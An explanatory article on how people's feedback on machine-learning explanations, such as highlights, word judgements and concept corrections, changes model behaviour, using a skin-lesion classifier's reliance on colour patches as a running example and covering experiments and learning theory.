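# User feedback on model explanations: which types change what a model does

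## What is feedback on a model's explanation, and what is it meant to change?

Many machine-learning models can show a reason for each answer, either by themselves or through a separate tool. An image classifier can mark the part of a photograph that most influenced its decision, and a language model can write out steps of reasoning before its reply. Feedback on an explanation is a person's response to that reason rather than to the answer. The person might strike out a piece of evidence, redraw the marked area, or write a sentence about what is wrong. Developers collect this feedback to change how the model reaches its answers, which may not happen even if its explanations look better.

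A classifier might be trained to sort photographs of skin lesions into benign and malignant. Its training photographs contain two cues, the shape of the lesion, which a dermatologist would examine, and a coloured patch on the skin beside it, which appears only in photographs of benign lesions. The classifier correctly labels a new photograph of a benign lesion with a patch, so someone who sees only the answer has nothing to correct. But its highlight (the shading that marks the most influential pixels) falls on the patch.

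The example simplifies a real case. The International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC) keeps a public archive of lesion images that many researchers use to train classifiers. *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) reports that colour calibration charts appear in 8,973 of 19,298 benign images (46%) and in none of the 2,506 malignant ones.

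*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a correlation as spurious if it links the answer to a feature that is irrelevant to the task as people intend it. The correlation becomes a shortcut once a model bases its decisions on it. Relevance therefore depends on what people want. Water behind a bird is a spurious cue for someone sorting birds by their bodies, but a useful one for someone sorting them by habitat. Ordinary training rewards only correct labels, regardless of which features people consider relevant, so if the water is easier to detect than the bird's body, the model tends to learn to rely on the water.

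More labels do not always help a model learn the intended rule. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) used tiny coloured images in which two different rules always gave the same answer, so no number of labels could distinguish them. A simulated user's corrections to the highlight did distinguish them, and moved one kind of classifier towards whichever rule the corrections were based on. A second kind, poorly suited to rules that depend on only a few pixels, hardly responded.

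The user of the skin-lesion classifier could object to the patch in several ways.

| Response | What the user does with the benign photograph |
|---|---|
| Accept or reject evidence | Marks the patch as "not a reason" |
| Correct the highlight | Erases the shading on the patch (spurious-region feedback), or paints shading onto the lesion (missing-region feedback) |
| Judge reasoning steps | Where the model writes its reasoning, marks the step "there is a patch, so this is benign" as wrong |
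| Comment in writing | "The sticker has nothing to do with the diagnosis. Look at the outline." |
| Rank alternatives | Prefers a highlight on the lesion to a highlight on the patch |
| Write a rule | "Never count a coloured patch as evidence for benign" |

### Kinds of explanation

The kind of explanation a model gives determines what a user can object to. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes four kinds and illustrates them with a bank's loan decision. A highlight gives the weight of each input, such as the applicant's salary and age. Some tools compute these weights from the model's gradients, which measure how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Others, such as the widely used LIME, try many variations of the input and fit a simple model to the results. An explanation by example shows a similar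 earlier application. A rule, such as "approve if salary is above 50,000 and age above 24", summarises how the model treats many applicants. A concept-based explanation uses human-named properties that lie between the raw input and the answer, such as "irregular border" for a skin lesion. Language models have added a fifth kind, written reasoning, which the model generates as text.

Highlights are the most common kind of explanation in this research, but they are ambiguous. Teso and colleagues give the example of a highlighted red sports car, where the shading doesn't show whether the model used the colour, the type of car or the mere presence of a car. Shading on the patch is ambiguous in the same way. A user who rejects it may mean "ignore this object", but the revised model may only have stopped responding to that shade of red.

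### The loop

Most systems that collect such feedback follow a cycle that researchers call explanatory interactive learning (XIL). Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, divide it into four parts:

1. *Select.* The system picks an example to show, at random or by some strategy, for instance one on which the model is unsure.
2. *Explain.* The model predicts a label, and an explanation method produces a reason for it.
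3. *Obtain.* The user checks both and returns a corrected label, a corrected explanation, or nothing if all is well. The system may have to translate the correction into a form that the training procedure can use.
4. *Revise.* The system updates the model, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

The choice made under *select* can keep users from seeing a shortcut. Nauta and colleagues found that their classifier was highly confident about benign images with patches, so a strategy that shows users only uncertain cases would tend to miss the photographs in which the classifier uses the shortcut.

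Teso and Kersting distinguish three cases. If the model is right for the right reasons, it needs no correction. If it is wrong for the wrong reasons, the user gives only the correct label, as in older interactive systems. The new case is a model that is right for the wrong reasons, like the skin-lesion classifier, where the user corrects the explanation.

Researchers studied feedback on models' explanations years before the practice had a name. In 2007 Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues, in *Toward Harnessing User Feedback For Machine Learning*, gave 13 students printed emails that a program had sorted into folders. Each email came with an explanation in the form of a rule, a list of keywords or a similar email, and the students were asked to write improvements on the page. They made 331 suggestions. About 53% concerned which words the program should consider, and the researchers judged that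 existing algorithms could use roughly half of the total. The form of the explanation affected what students suggested, with keyword lists drawing 69% of the suggestions about the weight of a word. A year later the group tried keyword feedback in a working email program. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, then fed the students' original comments into a classifier. When they turned comments on the keyword explanations into constraints on the classifier's parameters, it was about 5% less accurate on average than with corrected folder labels alone. When they instead used the students' chosen words as a second classifier, which labelled unsorted mail for the first to learn from, the result was better than with labels alone for 11 of the 13 students. Later work included EluciDebug, an email sorter whose users could change the weight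 of each word. In 2018 Teso and Kersting coined the term "explanatory interactive learning" and extended the approach to models whose workings users cannot read directly.

### Where the feedback goes

As the 2009 experiments suggest, the same comment can help or harm according to how it enters the system. There are three routes.

Feedback can change an output without changing the model. If the dermatologist overrides one diagnosis, the same classifier still processes the next photograph with a patch. A stored rule can repeat the override on every matching case. Teso and colleagues describe a system of this type, which applies users' edited rules as an overlay on the model's predictions. The overlay worked as a "band-aid" without retraining, but results deteriorated once the behaviour users wanted differed too much from what the model had learned.

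A user can also edit the model itself. EluciDebug lets users adjust word weights, and FIND, a tool for text classifiers, displays the words associated with each internal feature and lets the user switch a feature off. Such edits take effect immediately and apply to every later input, but only if the model has a part that corresponds to what the user objects to. For example, an older email sorter has a weight for the word "resume", but a deep image network has no single weight for "patch".

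The remaining route is retraining, which most research on highlights uses. The user's correction can be added through an explanation loss, which penalises the model during training when its highlight falls on an area the user has ruled out. Or it can be added to the training data as counterexamples, in which the patch changes but the label stays the same. Either way, the user supplies evidence whose effect on the model depends on the training procedure, so that effect needs to be measured.

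### How to tell whether it worked

Accuracy on unseen test images can miss the problem entirely, because researchers usually make the test set by setting aside a random part of the same collection, patches included. Nauta and colleagues' classifier had a specificity (the share of benign lesions it correctly calls benign) of 0.750 on the full test set. That figure averaged over two very different results, 0.999 on benign images with a patch and 0.537 on those without.

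The remedy is to measure accuracy on data where the shortcut no longer holds. Benchmarks can be designed for this. In one that Friedrich and colleagues use, each handwritten digit carries a small grey square whose shade depends on the digit in the training images but is random in the test images. An uncorrected network scored 99.9% on the training images and 78.9% on the test images, while a network trained without the squares scored 98.8% on the test.

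Measuring a shortcut's effect is harder with real photographs, and leaving out the patch images is a crude way to do it. When Nauta and colleagues used inpainting software to replace the patches with plausible skin, specificity on those images dropped from 0.999 to 0.788, still far above the 0.537 on images that never had patches. So only part of the gap comes from the shortcut. Photographs with patches also seem to show easier lesions, and *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (2023) offers a similar explanation for high accuracy on that group. A better test changes the patch while keeping the lesion fixed. When the researchers pasted patches into malignant images, sensitivity, the share of malignant lesions that the classifier catches, fell from 0.886 to 0.191. Filling the same area with skin caused no such fall, so the patches were not simply covering up something important.

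The results of this test need careful interpretation. The same researchers retrained the classifier on images from which they had removed the patches, so it could not have learned that patches mean benign. Pasting in patches still cut its sensitivity from 0.839 to 0.512. The researchers suggest that an unfamiliar object may make the classifier's predictions unreliable. If so, this may also explain some of the original classifier's collapse. Ordinary accuracy measures showed little of the repair, with specificity on the full test set rising from 0.750 to 0.775.

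All of these tests require someone to know what the shortcut is. *ICON decomposition* (2026) reports weaker correlations of the same type in the 2019 edition of the ISIC images, including rulers that appear more often beside melanomas. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) finds that a model that handles both images and text treats the blue or purple ink dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy as a sign of malignancy. A test set without patches would not reveal whether a model relies on rulers or ink.

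A second test is change in the explanation. Friedrich and colleagues put a number on it with their "wrong reason" score. The user marks the forbidden region, and the score is the fraction of that region which the model's highlight still counts as important:

WR = (forbidden pixels that the highlight marks) ÷ (all forbidden pixels)

A score of 1 means that the highlight covers the whole patch, and 0 means that it avoids the patch. A highlight that avoids the patch may still fall on something else irrelevant, so a score of 0 does not prove that the highlight is in the right place. Faults in the explanation method can also make the score misleading. In one example, a popular method put no shading on the grey square, even though such squares had plainly misled the network.

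People draw strong conclusions from explanations. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students the same sequence of predictions from a supposed learning system, with and without highlights. Without highlights, 35% believed that the system had learned the correct rule, compared with 65% when the highlights converged on the right pixels and 12% when they did not. This was a small study of a toy task, but it shows why an improved explanation cannot be treated as improved behaviour. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) measures the two separately for this reason, and finds that the effects of training on human-marked evidence depend strongly on the training objective.

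Correcting a handful of photographs is also of little use unless it changes how the model treats patches in photographs the user never saw. Researchers can test for this by giving the model corrections for only some of its training images and measuring its accuracy on new ones. With the grey squares, Friedrich and colleagues found that a few dozen corrections were enough for one method, while another needed considerably more. A correction may also fix only the shortcut that the user named. When they penalised attention to the patches in the ISIC images, the highlights revealed another shortcut they had not known about, the dark corners of the photographs.

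The last test is whether the feedback made the model worse at what it already did well. Nauta and colleagues' retrained classifier caught 86.8% of malignant lesions in the ordinary test set, down from 90.2% for the original. A different decision threshold might recover the loss, since the retrained classifier had also become slightly better at recognizing benign lesions, but a clinic that installed it unchanged would miss more cancers among patients whose images contain no patch. Feedback from real users can do much more damage. In the 2008 email program that Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues describe in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces*, keyword feedback improved on the baseline classifier for 60% of the 30 participants whose logs survived. The changes in accuracy ranged from a 54% gain to a 46% loss.

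## How much does each type of feedback tell the model?

A simple way to compare types of feedback is to count the different messages a user could send. The answer to a yes/no question carries one bit of information if both answers are equally likely, and a choice among N options carries at most log2 N bits. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) proves this limit for someone who tests N finished models and keeps one, so choosing among eight models conveys at most three bits about the test.

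| Response | Possible messages | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject one piece of evidence | 2 | 1 bit |
| Give a label from ten classes | 10 | 3.3 bits |
| Rank four explanations from best to worst | 4! = 24 | 4.6 bits |
| Mark any cells of a 7 by 7 grid laid over an image | 2^49 | 49 bits |

Rules are harder to place in this table. A user who picks "never count a coloured patch as evidence for benign" from a menu of 1,000 rules sends about 10 bits, far fewer than a full mask can hold. But the rule applies to every photograph with a patch, so in the ISIC images it replaces 8,973 separate objections.

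Real feedback usually falls well short of these limits. If a user accepts nine pieces of evidence out of ten, each response carries 0.47 bits on average, because the learner could usually have guessed it. Masks fall even further below their limit, since people draw connected shapes rather than scattered cells. Only 784 rectangles fit on a 7 by 7 grid, so a user who always draws one rectangle sends at most 9.6 bits per mask.

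### What the bits are about

A message can also be long without giving the model the information it needs. Labels cannot separate two rules that always agree, as with Teso and Kersting's coloured images. If every benign lesion in the training photographs had a patch and no malignant one did, each label would provide up to one bit of information about its photograph but none about whether to judge by the shape or the patch. A user who rejected the patch once would settle that with one bit.

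The useful quantity is therefore the mutual information between the feedback and what the learner is trying to find out, which is the average amount by which the feedback reduces the learner's uncertainty about it. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) applies the same distinction to language models. A written demonstration contains many bits, but only some are relevant to how to do the task. If the model instead makes k attempts at a problem and a checker marks each one right or wrong, the marks carry at most k bits, all of them relevant. The paper's hypothesis is that this cleaner signal lets reinforcement learning (training on such marks) succeed while changing very few of the model's parameters.

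A few extra bits of feedback can also make learning much easier if they carry the right information. *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) analyses a learner that has to find one hidden solution of L steps, with S possibilities for each step. The paper measures difficulty as, roughly, the length of the longest series of attempts in which each attempt could still surprise a learner that has taken in all the earlier feedback. The last column below applies the paper's formulas, which leave out constant factors, to five steps with ten possibilities each.

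| Feedback on each attempt | Difficulty grows as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| The first wrong step and its correction | L | 5 |
| The full correct solution | constant | 1 |

Feedback that names the first wrong step is one of six messages, counting "none", so it carries at most 2.6 bits, compared with 1 bit for a verdict on the whole. It still reduces the difficulty by a factor of 2,000, because the learner can work through the steps in order, trying up to ten possibilities for each, instead of trying whole combinations. Most real problems have more than one good solution, so the ratio should not be taken literally.

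### Feedback as a choice

To work out what a piece of feedback reveals about a user's wishes, a learner needs some model of how wishes lead to feedback. The most general one comes from Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, who treat every act of feedback as a choice from a set of options. The person is assumed to choose approximately what is best for their aims. The aims take the form of a reward function r, which gives each possible behaviour of the machine a score. Since a person may choose a word or a push rather than a behaviour, the model also needs a grounding function ψ, which maps each option to the behaviour it stands for. The probability that the person chooses option c from the set C is then

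P(c | r) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) ÷ Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))), summing over every option c′ in C

The number β describes how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always choose the best. If an option stands for many behaviours, the formula uses their average score. The learner uses the formula with Bayes' rule to infer the reward function from the observed choice, raising the probability of reward functions under which that choice was likely.

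Jeon and colleagues illustrate the scheme with robots, such as one that has to cross a room with a rug in it.

| Feedback | Options | What an option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Reward or punish | Reward: the path the robot took. Punish: the path the person had expected |
| Comparison | Two paths | The paths themselves |
| Correction | Every push the person could give the robot | The robot's path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
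| Statement about features, such as "avoid the rug" | Every instruction the person might give | All the paths that fit the instruction, each equally likely |

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines six types similarly and compares them in simulation. Its ratings run from 1 to 10, and its statements about features give a score to a whole group of situations.

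The same scheme can describe feedback on explanations if we replace paths across a room with ways of classifying a photograph. Suppose the learner starts out assigning equal probability to the user caring about the lesion and caring about the patch. It shows two highlights, one on each, and asks which is better. If the highlight on the cue the user cares about scores 1, the other scores 0, and β is 2, the user picks the higher-scoring highlight 88% of the time. After the user picks the lesion, the learner is 88% confident that the lesion matters. Such an answer supplies 0.47 bits on average, out of a possible 1. A second, independent answer for the lesion raises the confidence to 98%.

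How much a choice reveals depends on what else the person could have chosen, and often nobody has listed the alternatives. A learner can sometimes use what the person didn't say to infer what they want. For example, "Do not go into the water" is consistent with standing still, but a person who wanted the robot to stand still would have said so. Now suppose a user erases the shading on the patch but leaves it on a dark corner of the photograph. If the learner assumes that the user could equally well have erased both, it will count the untouched corner as approved, when the user may not have noticed it. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a learner can be wrong about the set of options and then draws worse conclusions about the reward.

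The value of a type of feedback also changes as the learner finds out more. In simulated navigation tasks, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations narrowed down the possible reward functions fastest at first. Later, comparisons were the better choice for making fine distinctions.

### Naming a feature that separates two examples

Reward-rational choice describes what feedback means but gives no guarantee about how quickly a model will learn from it. Such guarantees do exist for one kind of feedback on explanations, which Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*, introduced with an example about classifying animals:

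1. A new animal arrives, a seahorse.
2. The learner predicts a class and justifies it with an animal it has already seen: a mammal, because it resembles a horse.
3. If the class is right, the teacher does not respond.
4. If the class is wrong, the teacher gives the right one, fish, and names a feature that is true of the seahorse and false of the horse: "lives in water".

The feature only has to separate a group of animals like the seahorse from a group like the horse. It could not separate all fish from all mammals, since dolphins live in water too. Dasgupta and colleagues assume that the examples fall into m such groups, each with a single label, and that one feature is enough to tell apart any two groups with different labels.

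Their algorithm keeps a list of rules, each attached to an animal it has seen. When a rule gives a wrong answer, the algorithm narrows it by adding the opposite of the feature the teacher named. When no rule applies and the default answer is wrong, it starts a new rule with the named feature as its first condition. Every mistake adds exactly one condition to the list. There are at most m rules, because the algorithm only starts a rule for a group that no existing rule covers. Each rule has at most m conditions, because every condition after the first excludes at least one more group. The algorithm therefore makes at most m² mistakes, no matter how many features exist.

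Dasgupta and colleagues tried this on 101 animals with 21 yes/no features. The teacher was a program that named a separating feature at random. In the run they report, the algorithm made 14 mistakes before its rules were right. It had learned from a herring that animals without legs are fish, so it classified a sea snake as a fish and gave the herring as its justification. The teacher replied that the sea snake has no fins, and the algorithm changed its rule to require fins as well as no legs.

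This procedure would not help with the skin-lesion classifier as long as its answers are right, because the teacher gives feedback only after a wrong label. The guarantee also counts only wrong labels, so a learner that relied on the patch would satisfy it as long as patches kept matching diagnoses.

### One mistake or infinitely many

The bound of m² is a mistake bound, which means the learner makes at most m² wrong predictions on any sequence of examples, however long. For learning from labels alone, the best possible mistake bound is called the Littlestone dimension. It can be defined by a game in which an adversary picks each example, waits for the learner's prediction and then declares the opposite label correct. At least one rule the learner is considering must fit all the labels declared so far. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of rounds the adversary can be sure of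 continuing, whatever the learner predicts.

Formally, the Littlestone dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which each branching point holds an example, the two branches leaving it give that example different labels, and every path from top to bottom fits at least one rule. With N rules and two labels, the dimension is at most log2 N. A learner that always sides with the majority of the surviving rules eliminates at least half of them with each mistake.

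*Discriminative Feature Feedback with General Teacher Classes* (Bar Oz, Lechner and Sabato, 2025) defines a counterpart to the Littlestone dimension for feature feedback. This new dimension equals the best mistake bound that a deterministic learner can guarantee when the teacher is never wrong. The paper constructs a problem in which the new dimension is 1 while the Littlestone dimension is infinite.

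In their problem, each example is an endless list of yes/no entries, and its label is entry number n, where n is unknown to the learner. If the learner receives only labels, the adversary can always present a list with "yes" at infinitely many of the remaining candidate positions and "no" at infinitely many others. Whatever the learner predicts, the adversary can give the opposite label and still leave infinitely many candidates, so the learner can keep making mistakes forever.

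With feature feedback, the learner can predict "no" every time and justify it with a list it was given at the start, whose entries are all "no". The first time this prediction is wrong, the teacher has to name an entry that separates the new list from the old one. The teachers in this problem always name entry n, which is the rule, so the learner makes no further mistakes.

The result proves that feedback on reasons can make an impossible problem trivial, but much of the gap comes from the list being infinite. With 1,000 entries, the majority method makes at most nine mistakes from labels alone, and with a million entries at most 19. The teacher's reply is also unusually informative, since it gives away the whole answer. Bar Oz and colleagues show that feedback under the same protocol can also add nothing to labels. If the teacher only names features of the form "is this particular example",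 the best mistake bound is exactly the Littlestone dimension, the same as with labels alone. A dermatologist's objection to a patch is close to this kind of feedback if it affects only the photograph on the screen. It is much more useful if the training procedure can extend it to patches in general.

### When the teacher is wrong

So far the teacher has made no errors, but suppose now that up to k of its responses are false. In learning from labels, false responses do limited damage. Even a learner that knew the true rule would disagree with the k false labels, so some mistakes are unavoidable. Regret is the number of mistakes beyond those k. For a problem with Littlestone dimension D, the best achievable regret grows only as √(kD) + D. If a fixed share of the labels is false, the regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero as the rounds go on, which researchers call vanishing regret.

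Feature feedback has no such general guarantee. Bar Oz and colleagues give a simple method for any problem with a finite dimension d. The learner runs the best algorithm for a perfect teacher and restarts it after every d + 1 mistakes, since that many are possible only if at least one response was false. With at most k restarts, the learner makes at most (k + 1)d + k mistakes. They also show that no algorithm can do much better in general. For every d of at least 2, there is a problem with dimension at most d in which an adversary can force (k + 1)d − k − 2 mistakes, even if the learner randomises. With d = 10 and one false response in every 40 rounds, the adversary can force wrong predictions in about 22% of rounds, however long the learning continues. For d of 3 or more, a finite dimension therefore no longer guarantees vanishing regret.

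The proof uses secret sharing, a technique from cryptography that splits a number into parts so that any d of them are enough to recover it, but fewer give no information about it. In the constructed problem, each feature the teacher names is one part of the hidden rule, and the parts can be combined only if the learner justified its predictions with the same earlier example each time. A single false label can mean that the parts the learner collects by citing a particular example contain no information about the rule, and the learner cannot detect this until it has made d mistakes.

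The construction is artificial, but it isolates a real difference between labels and reasons. Later labels can outweigh a false one, whereas a false reason may become part of the model's rule and affect every case the rule covers. If the dermatologist hastily writes "ignore coloured spots", the classifier may stop using the pigment of the lesion itself, in photographs that nobody will check. A broad rule is efficient because it applies to many cases, which also makes a bad one more harmful. A system that accepts rich feedback therefore needs a way to undo it when people make mistakes.

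Dasgupta and colleagues' original algorithm has no way to do this, because it never removes a condition from a rule. *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020) gave the first version that tolerates errors, but its bound on mistakes grows with the square of k. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (Sabato, 2022) improved the bound with a small change to the original algorithm. A correct rule never needs more than m − 1 conditions, so Sabato's algorithm deletes any rule that reaches m conditions. This limits the total to m(m − 1) + mk mistakes. With 10 groups and 20 false responses, that is at most 290 mistakes, and each extra false response adds at most 10.

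The impossibility result does not show that feature feedback fails in practice. A learner can always ignore the named features and use only the labels, which already gives vanishing regret if the Littlestone dimension is finite. The impossibility can therefore arise only in problems where labels alone give no finite bound either. The result also depends on an adversary who chooses the examples and which responses are false. Sabato shows that if the examples instead arrive at random, and the groups are of the kind that Dasgupta and colleagues assume, the share of mistakes can fall to the teacher's own error rate. Her method is too slow to be practical, and she leaves open whether a fast one exists.

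Worst-case measures can also make an easy problem look impossible. Xu and colleagues describe a case in which the feedback states the best action but gives no information about the other actions' rewards. Their measure of difficulty can then be infinite, even though a learner that follows the advice succeeds immediately. They observe that language models often follow such advice without working out the rest of the reward function.

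In other respects the theory is too optimistic. Xu and colleagues' guarantees allow for noisy feedback but require it to be unbiased, meaning that on average the true description of the task fits the feedback at least as well as any other. If most users overlook the dark corners of skin photographs, their corrections are wrong in the same direction, and collecting more of them won't help. The theorems on feature feedback also assume that a named feature enters the learner's rules exactly as the teacher meant it. Metz, Lindner and colleagues point out in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that people want expressive ways to give feedback, while a learning algorithm needs input it can turn into updates.

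## Does accepting or rejecting single pieces of evidence change the model?

A yes or no about one piece of evidence is the easiest feedback to turn into a model update. Researchers have collected such answers about words in a document, concepts named by people, and features a network learned by itself. Each kind of answer can change the model's behaviour in cases the user never sees, but only if the program applies the answer to something those cases share.

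### Words

A simple text classifier gives every word a weight, so a user's judgement of a word can be used to adjust that word's influence. Raghavan, Madani and Jones (2006), in *Active Learning with Feedback on Both Features and Instances*, built a system that collects judgements on both documents and words. In each round, the user labels a document the classifier is unsure about, then looks at ten words and accepts those that would help to recognise the topic. The system multiplies the count of each accepted word by 10 in every document and retrains its classifier, a support vector machine, which looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two classes.

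The paper illustrates the effect with two documents. The on-topic document contains word A once and word B twice, and the off-topic one contains A twice and B once. With only two points, the widest-gap boundary is at right angles to the line joining them, so the weights are proportional to the difference between the points, (−1, +1), and both words matter equally. If the user accepts A, its counts are multiplied by ten and the documents become (10, 2) and (20, 1). The difference is now (−10, +1), so A has ten times the weight of B. Because each A in a new document also counts tenfold, one more A changes the score a hundred times as much as one more B. The user doesn't specify whether A counts for or against the topic, because the documents' labels determine that. Words the user doesn't mark keep their ordinary counts, so the classifier can still learn to use them.

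Eight people with no experience of these collections judged words for five topics. The researchers mixed the 20 most informative words for each topic, as measured on the fully labelled collection, with less informative ones. On average, people found 65% of the top 20, and 58% of the words they accepted were in the top 20. The corresponding figures for a classifier trained on 50 labelled documents were 38% and 35%. People took 2.8 seconds to judge a word and 14.3 seconds to judge a document.

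Judging words may also need less expertise. One participant kept confusing company earnings reports with reports of acquisitions, yet she missed only six of the 20 useful words for earnings. Her choices made the classifier learn faster than it did from labels alone. But people can only accept words they understand. Another participant rejected "ct" and realised that it stood for "cents" only after reading some of the reports.

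Raghavan and colleagues then replayed these judgements through the system. They measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that is high only if the classifier finds most of the relevant documents and wrongly selects few others. After seven labelled documents, F1 for finding news about Hurricane Mitch was 0.60 with word judgements and 0.04 without them. For distinguishing posts about cars from posts about motorcycles, it was 0.60 with them and 0.35 without, but after 22 documents the scores were 0.73 and 0.71.

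These comparisons count documents but not the time people spend judging words. At the average speeds, labelling seven documents and judging up to 50 words takes about four minutes, while labelling 22 documents takes about five. On four of the five topics, labelling 22 documents gave a better classifier than labelling seven and judging words. The exception was the hurricane topic, where 22 labels alone gave an F1 of only 0.08. Word judgements therefore seem most valuable for a rare topic with a distinctive name.

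Settles (2011), in *Closing the Loop*, made a fairer comparison by giving every method the same six minutes. His program, DUALIST, shows documents on one side of the screen and a list of words for each class on the other. It uses a naive Bayes classifier, which estimates how often each word occurs in each class and combines those frequencies to classify a document. Such classifiers usually add one imaginary occurrence of every word to every class, so that a word missing from the labelled documents does not get a probability of zero. When a user assigns a word to a class, DUALIST adds 50 more imaginary occurrences of that word to that class.

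Suppose the labelled baseball documents contain 1,000 words in total, the labelled hockey documents also contain 1,000, and the vocabulary has 1,000 distinct words. "Pitcher" occurs three times in the baseball documents and never in the hockey ones.

| | Probability in baseball | Probability in hockey | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the user's answer | (3 + 1) ÷ 2,000 = 0.2% | (0 + 1) ÷ 2,000 = 0.05% | 4 |
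| After the user assigns it to baseball | (3 + 51) ÷ 2,050 = 2.6% | 0.05% | 53 |

Each occurrence of "pitcher" in a new document now multiplies the odds of baseball by 53 instead of 4. DUALIST also uses the accepted words to guess the labels of the unlabelled documents, then learns from those guesses, giving each a tenth of the weight of a real label. Words that often appear near "pitcher" therefore become evidence for baseball too, even if nobody has judged them.

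Five members of Settles's research group each tried the program on three collections. In 13 of the 15 trials, judging both words and documents gave better results than judging documents alone. In one of the two exceptions, the user supplied only four words, all of his own choosing, and answered none of the program's questions. In the second, 71% of the user's word labels went to a single class, and the classifier began to favour it. The users spent most of the first three minutes on words and then moved on to documents, perhaps because they had run out of obvious words. In a simulation, accuracy fell when a program had to accept 100 words for a collection of news stories instead of 10, because it was accepting words as weak as "south" for corporate acquisitions.

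Neither system showed users how the classifier had used a word in a particular decision, but EluciDebug, the email sorter mentioned earlier, does. Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues (2015), in *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning*, designed it to show the words behind each prediction, with more important words drawn larger, and the number of messages in each folder, which also affects the result. A chart lists every word the classifier uses, with one bar for each folder. Users can add or remove words, or drag a bar up or down to change how much a word counts toward that folder.

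EluciDebug is also a naive Bayes classifier, and dragging a bar changes the number of imaginary occurrences. In DUALIST, the fixed 50 matters less as the user labels more messages and the real counts grow, whereas EluciDebug increases the imaginary count in proportion to the real one. Letting the user's opinion fade allows data to correct a mistaken user, but the program also gradually stops doing what the user asked. Kulesza and colleagues kept the opinion in force and added an unlimited undo button.

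In a test of the program, 77 people with little or no programming experience had 30 minutes to improve a classifier that sorted messages into hockey and baseball. The classifier started with five labelled messages in each folder, and participants could label another 1,185. Forty people used the full program. The other 37, the control group, used a version without explanations or word tools, so they could only label messages.

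Afterwards everyone predicted how a similar classifier would sort 12 short messages and gave reasons, which a researcher graded without knowing who had used which version. The full-program group averaged 15.8 points out of 24, 52% higher than the control group's 10.4. Most of the gap came from words that the classifier used but that had no obvious link to the topic. However, the full-program group could see a chart of important words during this test, so the score partly measures how well people read such a chart. Few people in either group realised that folder size mattered.

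According to the paper's abstract, users of the full program could correct mistakes "up to twice as efficiently". Kulesza and colleagues measured efficiency as the improvement in F1 divided by the number of actions, counting each labelled message and each word added, removed or adjusted as one action. F1 improved by 0.34 percentage points per action with the full program and 0.16 with the control version. The full-program group labelled 47 messages on average and made 61 changes to words, while the control group labelled 182 messages. An average per action favours the group that did less if the first few actions help most. But the control group's classifiers were also no better when the researchers compared the groups after equal numbers of actions.

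Comparing the groups by time spent gives a different result. After the half hour, F1 was 0.85 for the full program and 0.77 for the control version. But the control group's classifier could use only ten words at a time, while the other group had expanded theirs to about 36. When the researchers rebuilt all the classifiers with every word in the labelled messages, the control group scored higher, 0.94 to 0.87. Half an hour of plain labelling therefore worked better when there were plenty of messages and the classifier could use the full vocabulary. Word feedback helps more when there are few messages to label, for instance when someone has just created a folder. The experiment can't separate the benefit of seeing explanations from the benefit of editing words, because the control group had neither.

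### Concepts

A concept bottleneck model estimates human-named concepts from an image, such as "irregular border", and computes its answer from those estimates alone. A user can judge each estimate separately. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trained such models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from ten concepts, such as bone spurs, and to identify 200 species of bird from 112 attributes, such as wing colour.

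A user can overrule any of the estimates. Suppose a skin-lesion classifier of this type uses three concepts, and a dermatologist notices that it missed an irregular border.

| Concept | Weight | Estimate | Contribution | Contribution after the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular border | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| Blue-white veil | 1.5 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Several colours | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
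| Constant | | | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Total | | | −0.55 | 1.05 |

The formula 1 ÷ (1 + e^−total) turns the total into a probability that the lesion is malignant. Replacing the estimate of 0.2 with 1 raises that probability from 37% to 74%, and the diagnosis changes immediately, without any training. But the weight of 2.0 and the part of the network that detects borders stay the same, so if the next photograph has a similar border, the estimate will be about 0.2 again.

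Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by replacing estimates with the values recorded in the data. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 grades to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3. The bird classifier needed corrections to several groups of attributes before it improved much. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake and all birds of a species are assumed to look alike.

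Corrections can also make the answer worse. When Koh and colleagues trained an X-ray network mainly to predict the grade, with little weight on predicting the concepts, putting in the true concept values slightly increased its error. The final stage had adapted to the earlier stage's outputs, which no longer matched the concepts they were supposed to represent. Training the final stage separately, on true concept values, made corrections more effective but left the network slightly less accurate when nobody corrected it.

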